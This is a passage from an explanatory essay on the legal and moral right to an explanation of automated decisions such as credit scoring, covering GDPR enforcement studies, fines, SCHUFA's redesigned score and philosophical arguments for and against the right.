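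The guidelines would not bind the courts even in their final form, but they indicate how the authority intends to enforce the law. In the notice for its May workshop, CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the authority said it would publish the guidelines later in the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

### Using simpler models

Many of these problems disappear if the controller uses a model that people can understand directly. The lender with the three-item scorecard does not need SHAP or a search program. This is realistic in credit scoring, where banks have long used scorecards that add up weighted items, as Hinns and colleagues note. Górski cites research showing that banks tend to prefer simpler models that are accurate enough, and says this matches his own experience. But the GDPR and the AI Act demand transparency without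 limiting how complex a model may be.

Simple models also make false explanations easier to detect. Suppose a lender says it uses a weighted sum, and refuses two applicants who are identical except that one earns €2,000 a month and the other €4,000. It then tells a third, otherwise identical applicant that she would have been accepted if she earned €3,000. No weighted sum can produce that pattern, because the score must either rise or fall steadily with income. If the three applicants compared what they were told, they would know that the lender had misdescribed either its model or its decisions. They could rarely detect this if the model were unrestricted, because almost any set of explanations could then be true.

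If a complex model predicts repayment more accurately than a simple one, replacing it may mean refusing some people who would have repaid. The loss of accuracy depends on the task, and the banks' preference suggests that it is often tolerable in lending. Even a weighted sum may mean nothing to a customer if it has 200 items, though a statistician could follow it. The Dutch draft therefore counts only *small* regression models and decision trees as easy to explain, and lists larger ones with the models that the controller still has to make transparent.

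Some tasks may be too complex for simple models. A short scorecard can't process an applicant's covering letter or assess whether she wrote her own essay. If only a complex model can do the task, and nobody can explain its results well enough, the controller may have to leave the decision to a person.

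## Do people get explanations, and do these help them?

Much of what is known about how companies normally answer requests for an explanation comes from home insurance. Researchers asked customers of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to send a standard letter that cited the GDPR and asked for the logic behind any automated decision about their premium. Each insurer got one letter, from one of its own customers, so that it would respond as usual. The Swedish customers wrote in 2018 and 2019, and the others between December 2020 and May 2021.

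Two insurers never replied. The others took between two hours and two and a half months, and the Danish replies ranged from 45 to 661 words. Insurers typically named some kinds of data they used, such as address and age, but didn't tell the customer how these had affected her price. Two Danish companies did much better, listing the customer's actual data, down to the type of roof, and the exact price reductions, although one of them didn't explain how it had calculated the price.

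Several insurers denied that they had made an automated decision. A Finnish company wrote that a price was an offer, not a decision. Another said that an employee took part in the calculation and had the final say, and a Polish one described its software as merely supportive. Others cited business secrecy, but they did not consistently disclose less than the companies that never mentioned it. An earlier test had worse results, with none of the 15 consumer companies explaining their algorithms or automated decisions.

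In spring 2021 other researchers sat with 12 people in Germany as they tried to use the right against 11 household insurers. None of the 12 had made an access request before, and the researchers gave them the wording. Many still searched the insurer's website for several minutes before they found where to send the request. One company had put the information in a PDF linked from its privacy page.

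Ten of the 11 insurers answered, nine of them within about a month. The eleventh insurer's customer phoned after two months and learned that nobody read emails sent to the address it gave for data protection. One insurer replied with a form asking for consent to advertising. Another gave two customers different answers. The best reply listed all the data behind the premium, with figures and percentages for the weight of each factor, so the customer could compare insurers and see what might lower her premium.

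The samples are small, and the researchers recruited many of their volunteers from among colleagues and acquaintances. It is also unclear how many of the vague replies broke the law. A home insurance premium may not affect someone significantly enough to fall under Article 22. If it doesn't, insurers did not have to explain it, and those that gave better replies did more than the law required. All the requests predate the judgment in CK's case, so the results give later studies a baseline but don't show how companies behave now.

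### Disputes and fines

Courts were slow to apply the right. In 2021, almost three years after the GDPR took effect, an Amsterdam court ruled against Ola. EU Law Analysis (2021) described this as the first time a court had required an organisation to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. The post was written by legal scholars, who admitted they had expected these provisions to go unenforced.

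*The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU, and discusses the questions they raised about the right's scope, its content and how to balance it against other interests. The same questions arose when the insurers denied in their letters that a decision was automated, described pricing only in general terms or invoked secrecy. But case law covers only people who persisted, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after a three-sentence reply.

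Data protection authorities can also punish an inadequate explanation directly. Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025, according to its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). The company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not give them enough information when they asked why. It accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the company cooperated and worked hard to improve how it handled such requests. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the authority, said that a company whose software decides about people must be able to explain the main reasons in a way people can understand.

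Berlin's authority had dealt with a very similar case two years earlier. In May 2023 it fined Deutsche Kreditbank €300,000, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. The bank's computer had rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit history and a high income, who then asked why.

The fines show that a company can be penalised for an inadequate explanation even when the authority does not object to the automated decision itself. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. The Hamburg fine made up almost two thirds of the roughly €775,000 in fines that the authority had imposed by the end of September 2025, but no other case in its announcement concerned an automated decision. The customers in both cities also had an unusually good reason to complain, because they knew their finances were sound. A person with a mediocre credit record who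 is refused because of a mistake will probably assume that the refusal was correct.

A fine also doesn't necessarily help the people who complained. HmbBfDI reports that the company improved its procedures, but doesn't say whether any of the customers received a credit card or had their application reconsidered.

### SCHUFA's redesigned score

SCHUFA had refused to tell OQ the factors behind a score and their weights. In March 2026 it changed its method, replacing 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, with twelve that are each worth a certain number of points, according to the German consumer finance publisher Biallo (2026). People can look up their score and its criteria online and calculate the score themselves, according to Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*. SCHUFA also offers an explanation tool. It calls the new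 score the world's first "completely transparent" credit score and says that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time.

In principle, this is a large improvement. A model that adds up twelve items needs no special software to explain. Someone who knows the points can see what counted against her and work out how a change would affect her score, which covers both the Court's minimum and its suggestion about counterfactuals. She can also check the arithmetic, which CK could not do.

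People still complained after SCHUFA published its criteria. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by Germany's federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that advice centres recorded between March and May 2026. The cases show what can still go wrong after a company publishes its criteria. They can't show how common the problems are among the 68 million people on whom SCHUFA holds data, because the centres write up only especially striking cases.

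Some of the complaints were about missing information. One man asked specific questions about his score and received only a general explanation. Another asked SCHUFA for information and a correction in early April and had no reply by early May. A third wanted to correct how long he had lived at his address. SCHUFA would do this only if he paid for an official certificate of residence, and it did not tell him where the wrong information had come from. Several people could not understand why their rating had dropped on the day the system changed, although their finances had not changed. A published table of points does not explain such a drop, because that requires a comparison with the old method.

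Other people understood what had lowered their score but thought it should not count. They objected to losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank account. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one asked. A man with more than €300,000 in accessible savings and no debts scored 695 and felt this had harmed him. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA treated ordinary features of being young as risks. One criterion is the age of a person's oldest credit card, and no 22-year-old can have held a card for 15 years, though Biallo reports SCHUFA's assurance that a person's age is not among the criteria.

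A better explanation would not satisfy this second group, because they need someone to reconsider the criterion, or at least their own case. Some said they now felt forced to stay with their current providers to protect their score. The explanation had given them something to act on, but acting on it meant continuing to pay more for a bank account. The complaints cannot show whether SCHUFA's criteria predict missed payments well enough to justify this.

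SCHUFA's disclosure also covers only its own part of the process. A customer who knows her exact score may still not know how a phone company used it, and vzbv asks how people can find out how a score affected a particular contract. vzbv hopes for some improvement from a new section 37a of Germany's federal data protection act, which was due to apply from November 2026 and sets rules for how transparent scoring must be and what data it may use. People will still enforce their individual rights under the GDPR.

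Many people may never look at the new information. In a second article, Fiedler (2026) cites data from the comparison website Verivox suggesting that many had not used the free postal request for their SCHUFA data. Online access is easier, so more people may check their data now, but he considers this an open question.

### Feeling informed and being able to act

An explanation can satisfy someone without helping her. Suppose the lender in the previous section writes to the applicant with one missed payment: "We carefully considered your income, your time at your address and your payment history, and we are sorry that we cannot help on this occasion." She may find this courteous and fair, but if the missed payment was somebody else's, the letter has made her less likely to find out.

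Experiments need to measure separately whether people feel informed, understand the decision, notice when it is wrong, and get it changed. In 2018 experiments on styles of explanation, participants tended to consider a decision more just when they learned how each piece of information had influenced it, or which changes would have altered it, than when they were shown a comparable past case. They particularly liked explanations based on possible changes, known as counterfactuals, because these suggested what to do next. This is some support for counterfactuals, but participants were saying only that the explanations seemed useful, and had not yet used them.

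The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, studied how well people judge credit decisions. Participants who received more information about how the algorithm worked judged them less well on average, according to *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025), a post on the lawyers' blog Data Protection Report. The post presents this as support for the Court of Justice's view that controllers need not disclose the algorithm.

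The result is a good reason not to send every applicant a technical description, but a weaker reason to keep the description from everyone. A consumer adviser or statistician might find an error in the same material that confused the participants, and a controller could send the applicant a short letter and make the details available to someone helping her. The finding also concerns only one kind of extra information. An applicant could check a statement that the lender recorded a missed payment in March much more easily than a description of the algorithm.

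Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, goes furthest in worrying that explanations could leave people satisfied but powerless. He points to research on procedural justice, which has found that people can value transparency and a chance to take part even when neither affects the outcome. Companies write the explanations themselves and have an interest in avoiding blame, and he notes that the right to an explanation is "not a right to an accurate explanation". He fears that companies will use agreeable explanations to calm people who ought to object, and that the judgment in CK's case makes this easier by excluding technical information that outsiders would need to test a company's account.

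That slightly overstates the law, since the judgment rules out inaccurate explanations and still lets controllers add technical details. But his practical point holds, because the recipient can seldom show that an explanation is false. He also expects controllers to stall by using the Court's procedure for trade secrets, since the authorities that must review the secret material are already overloaded.

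Metikoš wants to keep the right and hopes that courts will interpret Article 86 of the AI Act more ambitiously, so that it requires models people can understand directly and gives critical outsiders as much access as possible. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, also think access to information is not enough for people who cannot interpret it or act on it, but they conclude that explanations should be designed to help people do both, and that the right should remain a central part of how automated decisions are regulated.

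### Poor enforcement or a weak remedy?

One view of these disappointing results is that the right is sound but badly enforced, and that companies ignore requests or send vague replies because they rarely face consequences. That would call for more inspections and fines. Another view, close to Edwards and Veale's, is that an individual explanation is a weak remedy even when the company provides a good one. In that case, effort would be better spent on checking systems before anyone is refused.

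An invented example shows how both could be true. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people. One hundred ask why, and half of them receive an adequate explanation. Twenty of those 50 notice the mistake and contest the decision, and 10 get their loan. If perfect enforcement got everyone who asked an adequate explanation, and nothing else changed, 20 people would get their loan. That is twice as many, but the other 980 would still be without one.

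Most of the loss in this example occurs because people never ask for an explanation. If the lender had to send an adequate explanation with every refusal, the same rates would produce 200 successes. That number is probably too high, since people who ask are likely to be more determined than the rest. If the employee who reviewed the contested cases always confirmed the computer's decision, there would be no successes, however good the explanations were.

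The evidence covers only part of this sequence. In the insurance studies, researchers recruited the people who asked, gave them the wording and analysed the replies. They learned a lot about the quality of the answers, but little about how many customers would have asked unprompted, and nothing about whether a good answer led to a lower premium. Those replies, the German fines and SCHUFA's unanswered letters suggest that enforcement is poor. The British finding about technical detail suggests that the remedy itself is weak, as do the complaints from people who knew why they had lost points but could do nothing about it. Evidence for one problem doesn't rule out the other.

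A controlled experiment could help show whether the problem is weak enforcement or that explanations don't help people. Researchers could give participants invented loan refusals, some containing a mistake, and randomly assign them to receive no explanation, a typical vague letter, a full explanation like the one in the previous section, or the full explanation plus help from an adviser. Participants would earn money for challenging wrong decisions and lose some for challenging correct ones, so that challenging every refusal would not count as success. If the full explanation made people much better at identifying mistakes, the disappointing results in practice would look more like a failure of enforcement. If it barely improved on the vague letter, stricter enforcement would achieve little. If it worked only with an adviser, the right might still be valuable, but mainly to people who can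 get help.

Such an experiment would leave out the employee who has to reconsider the decision, so it would need to be combined with records from real cases. An authority that orders a company to explain a decision could ask the complainant some months later whether she contested the decision and what happened. SCHUFA could publish how many people asked it to correct their data before and after March 2026, and how many succeeded. If successful corrections rose, and SCHUFA had not made more mistakes in the meantime, that would be good evidence that the new score had done more than make people feel informed.

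European regulators will soon have a chance to collect such information. On 11 November 2026 the EDPB announced that its coordinated enforcement action for 2027 would concern automated decisions in recruitment, including those made with AI. National authorities that choose to join will examine how employers that screen candidates with automated tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Recording whether employers answer requests properly would measure compliance, but to find out whether the answers help, the authorities would also have to ask how many rejected candidates requested an explanation, how many then challenged the result, and how many were reconsidered by someone with the power to invite them to an interview.

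## Does an individual have a moral right to an explanation?

The Court of Justice could decide what the GDPR requires, but not whether people have a moral right to an explanation. If they do, a company can wrong an applicant by refusing to explain its decision, even in a country with no such law. Otherwise, the GDPR's right is a policy choice, and lawmakers could reverse it if the burdens of providing explanations outweighed the benefits.

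In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins her defence of a moral right with Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police arrest Josef K., and the authorities execute him about a year later without anyone telling him the charge or how the proceedings work. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a statistical model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poor teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why the city had fired them. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

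Vredenburgh's argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent and pursue their own interests when they deal with institutions they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque institutions threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

She takes this structure from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who treats rights as limits on what powerful people and institutions may do at their own discretion. On this view, a burden is tolerable if nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it.

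### Why self-advocacy matters

Informed self-advocacy combines several abilities. People need to be able to tell decision-makers about their interests and values, which Vredenburgh calls representation, for instance by commenting on a proposed rule. They need agency, which here means being able to plan around the rules, for example by paying off a debt before applying for a mortgage. They also need to be able to hold decision-makers accountable for mistakes and unfair treatment. Agency depends partly on accountability, because it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for something if a clerical error could ruin the plan and nobody would correct it.

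This interest is weighty only in some institutions. In a hierarchy, a few people make rules for many others, and no one person knows how the whole organisation works. That would matter less if people could leave. Vredenburgh therefore limits her argument to institutions that people cannot avoid, including private ones that distribute goods too important to go without. For example, someone who needs a loan to buy a home or study has little choice about dealing with lenders. The right also doesn't apply when the stakes are low. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) note in *Algorithmic decision-making* that this restriction is common.

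None of this depends on computers. Josef K. deals only with human officials, and they leave him as helpless as any algorithm could. Vredenburgh also describes an attempt in Indiana to automate decisions about who qualified for welfare. People received notices denying them benefits for "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have phoned a caseworker and learned that they had forgotten a signature. A missing signature is easy to explain, so the problem was that nobody was available to tell them, not that the software was complex.

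The moral right is therefore broader than the GDPR's. On Vredenburgh's view, a bank manager who refuses a loan without giving reasons may owe the applicant an explanation, although Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover the decision. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons as part of good administration, but that duty binds the EU's own institutions, and Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, points out that it does not help people against banks or insurers. He hopes a right to personal autonomy could support a right to explanation instead, but sees significant obstacles there too.

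### Why explanations, and of what kind?

People can sometimes challenge a decision without an explanation if they have other evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for. All the applications involved personality tests, and every employer rejected him. No employer explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint.

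Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a father who is a lawyer. An applicant might learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score and still not see anything wrong. To object that the score is a poor sign of trustworthiness, she would need to know that the employer treats it as one. This is a good argument for giving people the reasons behind a criterion. It also supports giving them a lawyer, which Vredenburgh accepts, since she wants people to have free access to experts and advocates.

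The explanations Vredenburgh has in mind differ from those in the judgment in CK's case. To hold a lender accountable, applicants need to know its rules and the main reasons for them. To plan their next application, they need to know what generally causes people to meet those rules, such as the habits that make borrowers more likely to repay. Vredenburgh distinguishes this causal knowledge from counterfactuals about a model's inputs and outputs. She thinks people don't usually need to know the actual motives behind the decision in their own case.

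Her best example is an Australian government system for finding people who had been overpaid welfare. It treated annual income as if it were earned evenly through the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notice.

The example works because the mistake was in the rule. Our invented loan applicant, who scored 460 when she needed 500, might instead have somebody else's missed payment on her file. Publishing the rules would not reveal that mistake. She would also need her own data, and if the model were complex, even the rules and data together might not show which entry led to the refusal.

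### The cost of explaining

Vredenburgh considers the dilemma that a short explanation may be too crude to help anyone, while a detailed one may be useless to people who cannot afford an expert. Tailoring each explanation to its recipient would solve this but would be very expensive for the institution. She proposes requiring only a high-level description of the rules and providing experts to help people use it. Experts who see many cases can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as a test that repeatedly excludes people with the same illness.

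Some processes may be too complex for even a reasonably accurate summary. Vredenburgh would prohibit such a process if it imposes serious harms or decides on entitlements and people have no opportunity to understand how to meet its rules. She allows more abstract explanations when an institution distributes benefits and the main concern is that everyone competes on equal terms. This helps her explain why American law requires lenders to give reasons for every refusal of credit, but requires employers to justify their hiring practices only when there is evidence of discrimination.

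She also uses existing laws as evidence that the cost is tolerable. American credit law is a good test because lenders' duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit has survived a change in enforcement policy. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the federal consumer finance regulator said in 2022 and 2023 that lenders could not avoid this duty by claiming that their model was too complex. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but the duty still applies. However, these laws require much less than Vredenburgh does. A lender can list the main reasons for a refusal cheaply, but defending each criterion and paying for independent advisers would cost much more.

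### Trust and continuing consent

Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start instead from the relationship between a company and the people who give it their data. Informed consent is often treated as a single event in which a person learns what a company will do and agrees to it. This does not work well when the company later reuses the data for purposes that neither side could have predicted. Kim and Routledge argue that informed consent can survive this problem if we understand it as an assurance of trust in an incomplete transaction, though some writers conclude that it is dead.

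They argue that consent to unpredictable uses of data is incomplete unless people have some assurance that they can trust the company, and that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards contributes uniquely to that assurance. They conclude that a right to a later explanation helps complete the original consent.

Kim and Routledge distinguish two uses for such an explanation. A *remedial explanation* helps someone the company has harmed seek redress. Their example is Jamie Hansson, who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. Her husband received a credit limit 20 times higher than hers, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's customer service blamed the algorithm, and Goldman Sachs, which issued the card with Apple, said it did not base decisions on gender. Kim and Routledge think she should have learned which features of her data had produced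 the difference.

An *updating explanation* helps people decide whether to withdraw from an arrangement whose terms have effectively changed. The American retailer Target sent a teenager coupons for baby clothes after its software correctly inferred from her online activity that she was pregnant. She did not lose a loan or a job, and such an advertisement would probably fall below the GDPR's threshold of significant effects. The argument from trust still gives her a claim to an explanation, because she may not have expected the company to use her shopping data this way.

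The weakest part of the argument is the claim that only explanations can give people grounds for trust, since independent audits or strict liability for harm could also do so. But an audit would not normally tell a particular customer that a company had started using her data in a way she would have refused, so the claim is easier to defend for updating explanations than for remedial ones.

The argument also works best where people have consented. In *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola apply it to lending, where they think distrust of financial services adds to distrust of algorithms. A borrower agrees to give a lender her data, but she may never have agreed to anything with the credit agency that scores her, and a welfare claimant can hardly refuse to give information to the state. Vredenburgh's argument fits these cases better, because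 it applies when people cannot avoid an institution.

### What would the right be a right to?

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, asks what an explanation must contain to achieve what supporters of the right want from it. She relies on two fairly uncontroversial ideas from philosophy. The first is that we can at least partly explain an event by identifying a *difference-maker*, a factor without which the event would not have happened. The second is that the difference-maker we should mention depends on why someone is asking.

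Suppose a bank refuses someone a mortgage and tells her that her lack of a long loan history made the difference. That is enough if she only wants to know what to change. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs what Taylor calls a *reason explanation*, which gives the motivation or justification for using that factor. A long loan history might be evidence that people use credit responsibly, or it might simply be correlated with wealth, in which case the bank is helping to entrench inequality.

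Taylor sees three obstacles to a right to such explanations. First, difference-makers may not be reliably available for complex systems. Second, reasons are even harder to obtain, because an automated system is not the kind of thing that has them, and asking it for its reasons is like blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. Third, even if institutions could provide everything people wanted, they would have to accept far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced, so the case for the right would have to be very strong.

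She therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, even if no one can find out why. She admits it is unclear how well this would protect the other things people want from explanations, such as control over their own lives.

Taylor's point about reasons is correct for the software but less convincing for the bank. People at the bank chose to use loan history, or at least approved a model that uses it, and they can be asked to defend that choice. Taylor considers this reply and answers that companies usually keep their reasons secret. But a right to explanation would be meant partly to overcome secrecy, so secrecy can't show that the right is impossible. Her objection is stronger when a model has found a pattern by itself and nobody at the bank knows the model is using it. Vredenburgh could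 also accept the extra scrutiny, since she already thinks that human institutions owe people explanations.

### Karlan and Kugelberg's objection

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no such right. They reject several versions of it, including the one closest to the GDPR, a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, as well as versions based on public reason or on explaining a whole system. In their view, these rights are "either superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way" to secure what matters morally.

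They accept that there are exceptions, where only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified. But they think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right.

They also object that supporters demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar areas of policy based on social or natural science. This is a good challenge to anyone who thinks algorithms are special, but it has less force against Vredenburgh, who bases her argument on power and opacity wherever they occur.

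### Could something else serve a refused applicant better?

The case of the applicant with the wrongly recorded missed payment can test this objection. If accuracy, appeal or compensation would help her as much as an explanation, a right to an explanation seems unnecessary.

A person's interest in an explanation can conflict with their interest in an accurate decision. Suppose an opaque lender wrongly refuses 30 of every 1,000 reliable applicants. Its competitor uses a simpler model and wrongly refuses 50, but it explains every refusal and corrects 10 of those mistakes as a result. That still leaves 40 people wrongly without a loan, 10 more than at the opaque lender. Before applying, someone who cares only about getting the loan should choose the opaque lender.

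After the refusal, she cannot use the general error rate to show that she is one of the 30. A better model might not have helped her either, because the mistake is in her data. Even a perfect scoring rule will produce the wrong result if the lender applies it to somebody else's missed payment.

An appeal could help her a great deal if an employee goes through her file with her, because she will see the missed payment and can say that it isn't hers. But it would help by showing her what the lender held against her, which is much of what an explanation would have contained. If the employee reviews the file alone, he will see a missed payment and a score of 460, and will probably confirm the refusal.

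*Beyond Explanation* (2026), which also uses the example of a refused loan applicant, takes a middle position. It distinguishes explaining why a decision was made from being able to challenge whether it was correct, and argues for access to evidence before a dispute reaches court. A copy of the payment record might be more useful to this applicant than the most faithful account of how the model used it. This supports Karlan and Kugelberg's claim that explanations are not always the best way to secure what matters, although she would still need to know which record to ask for.

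Compensation could cover what an applicant loses if a mistaken refusal makes her borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. A regulator might check a sample of refusals and order lenders to pay without waiting for complaints. But somebody has to find the mistake first, and money alone would leave the false record in place for the next lender to use.

The comparison changes if the lender was right to refuse her. She has nothing to appeal and no claim to compensation, but she may still want to know how to qualify next year. She could find out from a public scorecard or an online calculator. She might also object to one of the criteria, as SCHUFA's critics objected to the use of house moves, but the lender could publish its rules and the reasons for them without writing to each applicant.

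Other measures can therefore often replace an explanation of her particular case, but they usually give her some of the same information in another form. The explanation is hardest to replace when the model is complex and the mistake concerns only her.

### The defenders' reply

Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (2026) probably gives the best reply. He first argues that even if accuracy is what matters, a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the final decisions, because people often make those decisions with the model's help. In one experiment he cites, participants who had to identify deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help, and 53.9% of the time with a system that was itself right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer.

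People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those using a tool that was 85% accurate made worse choices than those using one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort.

These results show that a better model does not guarantee better decisions, but they do not show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that the usual attributions and counterfactuals have made little difference in such experiments, though explanations designed for a particular task have sometimes helped. The argument also has little bearing on a loan refusal that no human reviews, which is the GDPR's central case.

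Buijsman's argument about contestation applies there too. Someone who accepts all the facts behind a decision can still dispute the reasoning, but he sees no good way to do so without an explanation. Statistics about the system's performance would not tell that person what to argue against. He adds that it matters whether people could influence a decision themselves, even if the outcome would have been the same. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) similarly bases rights to explanation in court on procedural justice and the value of being able to contest decisions.

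Buijsman's argument still allows institutions to use opaque systems. He describes a health insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score highly enough. It sends the rest to employees, who decide without the software's help, so there is always a person who can explain a rejection. A lender could do the same. This answers part of Taylor's objection, because an employee can have reasons even if the software can't. Using employees would cost more than automatic refusals, and they would make mistakes of their own.

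The remaining disagreement is partly about how often explanations reveal mistakes that nothing else would. Suppose a lender spends €5 on explaining each of 10,000 refusals, and this uncovers 20 wrongful refusals that no audit or appeal would have found. Each correction then costs €2,500. Karlan and Kugelberg could argue that the lender would achieve more by spending the money on better data. A defender could reply that nobody knows in advance which 20 people need an explanation, so a general right may be the only way to protect them. This can justify a general right even though such cases are rare, provided they are serious.

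They could agree on those figures and still disagree about whether the other 9,980 people were owed an explanation, and more evidence about error rates cannot settle that question. If explanations matter only because they correct mistakes, the lender has wasted almost all of its money. But if people are also entitled to understand how a powerful institution has treated them, and to plan accordingly, most of the 9,980 have received something they were owed.

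### Which arguments depend on being the person decided about?

Much of this reasoning supports a right only for people whose own applications or data are involved. A neighbour who never applied for a loan has no refusal to contest and no application to improve, so Vredenburgh's arguments from accountability and agency do not entitle her to an explanation of someone else's decision. Kim and Routledge's argument does not help her either, unless the company has her data too, because the explanation is meant to complete a consent that she never gave.

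Representation supports a broader claim to explanation, because people can use an explanation before anyone applies the rule to them. Vredenburgh's example is the American procedure in which a government agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasons and invites public comment. But she grounds the claim in people's interest in influencing rules that shape their own lives, which does not obviously cover someone the rules will never affect.

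Taylor's concern about social harm does not depend on a decision about any individual. If YouTube's recommendations spread conspiracy theories, people who never use the site may suffer from the effects on public debate. That is a reason to prevent the harm, but it does not establish a right to an explanation, and Taylor would examine the outcomes instead. Giving those people their own claim to an explanation would require a further premise, such as Seth Lazar's view that those who authorise the use of power must be able to check that it is legitimate.

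## What is meant by a social right to explanation?

David Berry, a professor of digital humanities at the University of Sussex, has proposed a "social right to explanation", which people could use even if an automated decision had never denied them anything. He used the phrase in a 2019 talk in Paris, *The Explainability Turn*, and developed the idea in *Explanatory Publics* (2023), a book chapter first published in 2021.

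### Berry's argument

Berry starts with the economics of software. Companies own the code and keep it secret, so most people see only what appears on the screen. They accept this because "smart" devices are convenient. Berry thinks the secrecy is deliberate, since companies profit from collecting data and manipulating behaviour in ways the public might reject if it could see them. He spent three hours trying to opt out of data collection on the Huffington Post's website. In January 2020 the site listed 29 companies that collected data, and a link to Google's advertising partners showed another 163.

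Similar systems now help institutions decide who gets bail, a loan, insurance or welfare benefits. People who are turned down can't see how the computer reached its result and have little means of redress. Berry expects this "explanatory deficit" to cause discontent and make governments seem "remote, unchecked, and inexplicable". Institutions that rely heavily on such systems might then face a crisis of legitimacy, because they would keep producing results people find unacceptable and be unable to change course.

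He also argues that a society is democratic only if it ensures that its citizens can develop "a capacity for explanatory thought", which lets them question ideas, practices and institutions. He concludes that citizens can demand explanations from institutions and the technologies they use. He calls groups of people with the skills to discuss and challenge these technologies "explanatory publics".

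The argument for a social right depends less on Berry's critique of capitalism than he suggests. A city council that wrote its own software and made no profit from it could still hide how it decides, and residents would have the same reasons to ask for an explanation. His prediction of a legitimacy crisis is also a weak basis for a right, because it concerns whether people will accept an institution rather than whether they should. People might trust a government that hides an unfair system and stop trusting it once the system is explained. *Beyond Transparency* (2025), by the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, cites Onora O'Neill's observation that public distrust of administration grew in the years when governments pursued transparency most forcefully. If there is a social right, it has to come from Berry's claim about what a democracy owes its citizens.

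### Explanations as products and processes

Berry criticises the kind of explanation that organisations usually give, which he calls an *explanatory product*. This is a finished item such as a diagram, a technical description or a list of counterfactuals. He thinks the law encourages such products because designers want something they can show to a user and that provides "legal cover". They may settle for an explanation that is persuasive or merely good enough. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) make a similar criticism of AI in government, where transparency efforts tend to produce technical objects that the public often finds hard to understand.

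Berry would prefer an *explanatory process*, in which a public could "walk" through a contentious decision step by step and discuss whether it was acceptable. He doesn't describe such an event in detail, but the invented lender with the three-item scorecard could, for example, show the scorecard at a public meeting and enter the details of an invented applicant. People could change her income or address and see how the score changed. Unlike someone who receives a refusal letter, they could also ask follow-up questions, such as why the threshold was 500. A real applicant would have to agree to the use of her details, because it would expose her finances. Some researchers on explainable AI have moved in the same direction. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) treats explanation as an activity that people carry out for a purpose in a particular setting.

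A walk-through would be much less useful for a model with millions of parameters, because the steps are mostly multiplications and the audience would learn nothing from following them. Berry's account also has a gap, because he wants explanations to answer "why?" but describes a process that shows how a result was computed. People at the meeting could watch the score fall when the applicant moves house and still not know why the lender thinks this matters.

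Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Berry, but Pamuk's proposal deals better with both problems. She argues that technical disclosure leaves citizens dependent on experts, who often work for the companies that built the system. She thinks officials should instead justify the system as a whole, including its goals, how well it meets them, and how it distributes benefits and burdens across society.

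Berry could accept much of this. The walk-through could start before any computation, with the officials who bought the system and decided what it should predict. One of his own examples is a reported plan by Mercedes-Benz to program self-driving cars to save their occupants even if more pedestrians would die. Following the car's calculations would not explain that priority, because people at the company would have chosen it.

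Berry also gives education a large role. He worries that software is weakening people's ability to reason, for instance by completing their searches and nudging their choices, and that wealthier people can buy better tools. A right to ask questions might then mainly benefit those who are already confident and well educated. He therefore ends his chapter by calling for education to build explanatory publics, but does not discuss what schools should teach or who would pay. Stamboliev (2024), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, similarly rejects the view that explainable AI is enough to empower citizens.

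### Three versions of the right

A "social right to explanation" can mean a claim held by a group that a system affects, a claim held by the whole public, or a civic capacity that institutions should help people develop. Berry's chapter combines the last two. We can distinguish these versions by asking who holds the right, who owes the explanation, what they must explain, and what happens if they refuse.

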